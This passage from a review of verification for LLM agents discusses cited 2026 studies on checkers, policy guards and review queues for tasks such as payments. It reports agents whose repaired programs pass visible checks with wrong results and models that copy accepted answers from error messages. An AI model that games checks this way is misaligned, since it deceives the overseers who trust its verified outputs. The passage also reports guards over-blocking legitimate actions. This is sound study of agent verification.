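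*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) also checked whether the results were correct. Agents wrote programs to compute figures from Eurostat data, and when a program failed, they received diagnostic feedback and tried again. All 20 repaired programs ran, but only 14 gave the correct answer. The other six passed the visible check with a wrong result. New programs generated without the feedback were correct about as often, in 10 of 15 cases.

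A more informative error message raises the pass rate, but some of the increase may come from copying the message. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a checker for translations of English sentences into logic. Models had up to three attempts to correct each of 500 rejected translations, and succeeded in 4.8% of cases without an explanation, 22.8% with a short diagnosis and 62.6% when the message included acceptable versions. The last figure is weak evidence that the models understood their mistakes. Similarly, if `verify` rejected an invented due date with the message "the only date in the letter is 1 December 2026", the model might return that date, and a simple text search would accept it.

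*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests a check that detects when a data service has returned an incomplete or incorrect result without reporting an error. The program can then answer "unknown" or try to repair the result. In 216 counting tasks with kinds of fault the method was not designed for, repair gave 38 more correct counts than answering "unknown", but also 49 more wrong ones, which the program marked as verified. A payment program should therefore treat a repaired value as unverified until it passes a check against evidence that the repair did not use.

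### Writing and maintaining the rules

LeanGuard's policies for τ²-bench are short, with 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. DTap also required reviewed descriptions of 199 tools. A model drafted the τ²-bench rules and people corrected them by hand. Lean's proofs can't catch a mistake in those rules, because they show only that the program applies the rules as written.

When a system denies any action that lacks evidence, mistakes and omissions can block legitimate actions. On DTap, blocking a single action, patient registration, accounted for more than half of the lost tasks. LeanGuard also stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do, and almost half of these were general shell commands. If the company adds a field to its payment tool, someone also has to update the policy, or it may block correct payments.

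Models can write checks, but someone has to test those checks on correct cases as well as wrong ones. In *VerifierBench*, eight model-written checkers rejected every valid solution they were given. None of them had fully accepted its own example of a valid solution during development.

### Review queues and delays

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier of completed retail tasks rejected 61% of the invalid ones and 17% of the correct ones. A checker with these rates, applied to 1,000 payments of which 30 were wrong, would send about 183 to staff, including 18 of the wrong ones. If each review costs 5 euros, each wrong payment costs 1,000 euros and reviewers catch every error sent to them, the reviews would cost about 915 euros and prevent about 18,000 euros in losses. Under these assumptions, the checker would save more than the reviews cost if more than about 0.14%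 of payments were wrong.

The calculation assumes that reviewers are careful, but nine out of ten payments in their queue would be correct. With so few errors to find, they may start approving by reflex, as many users of Claude Code seem to do. Additional checks make the queue longer. If three independent checks each hold 5% of correct payments, together they hold about 14%. Handschuh and colleagues accept this for a payment desk and let the strictest verdict from any source decide, because holding a payment delays it by a day, while releasing a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. They advise against this rule where delay is itself harmful, for example for emergency calls.

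Most of the delay comes from calling models again, because checks in ordinary code are fast. Verma's three-step pipeline needed at least three model calls per run, but Haiku needed more than nine per completed run. In the test of faulty data services, runs took 18.9 seconds with the coded check and 47.2 seconds with a model as judge. That delay is acceptable for an invoice due in four weeks but may not be for a customer in a live chat.
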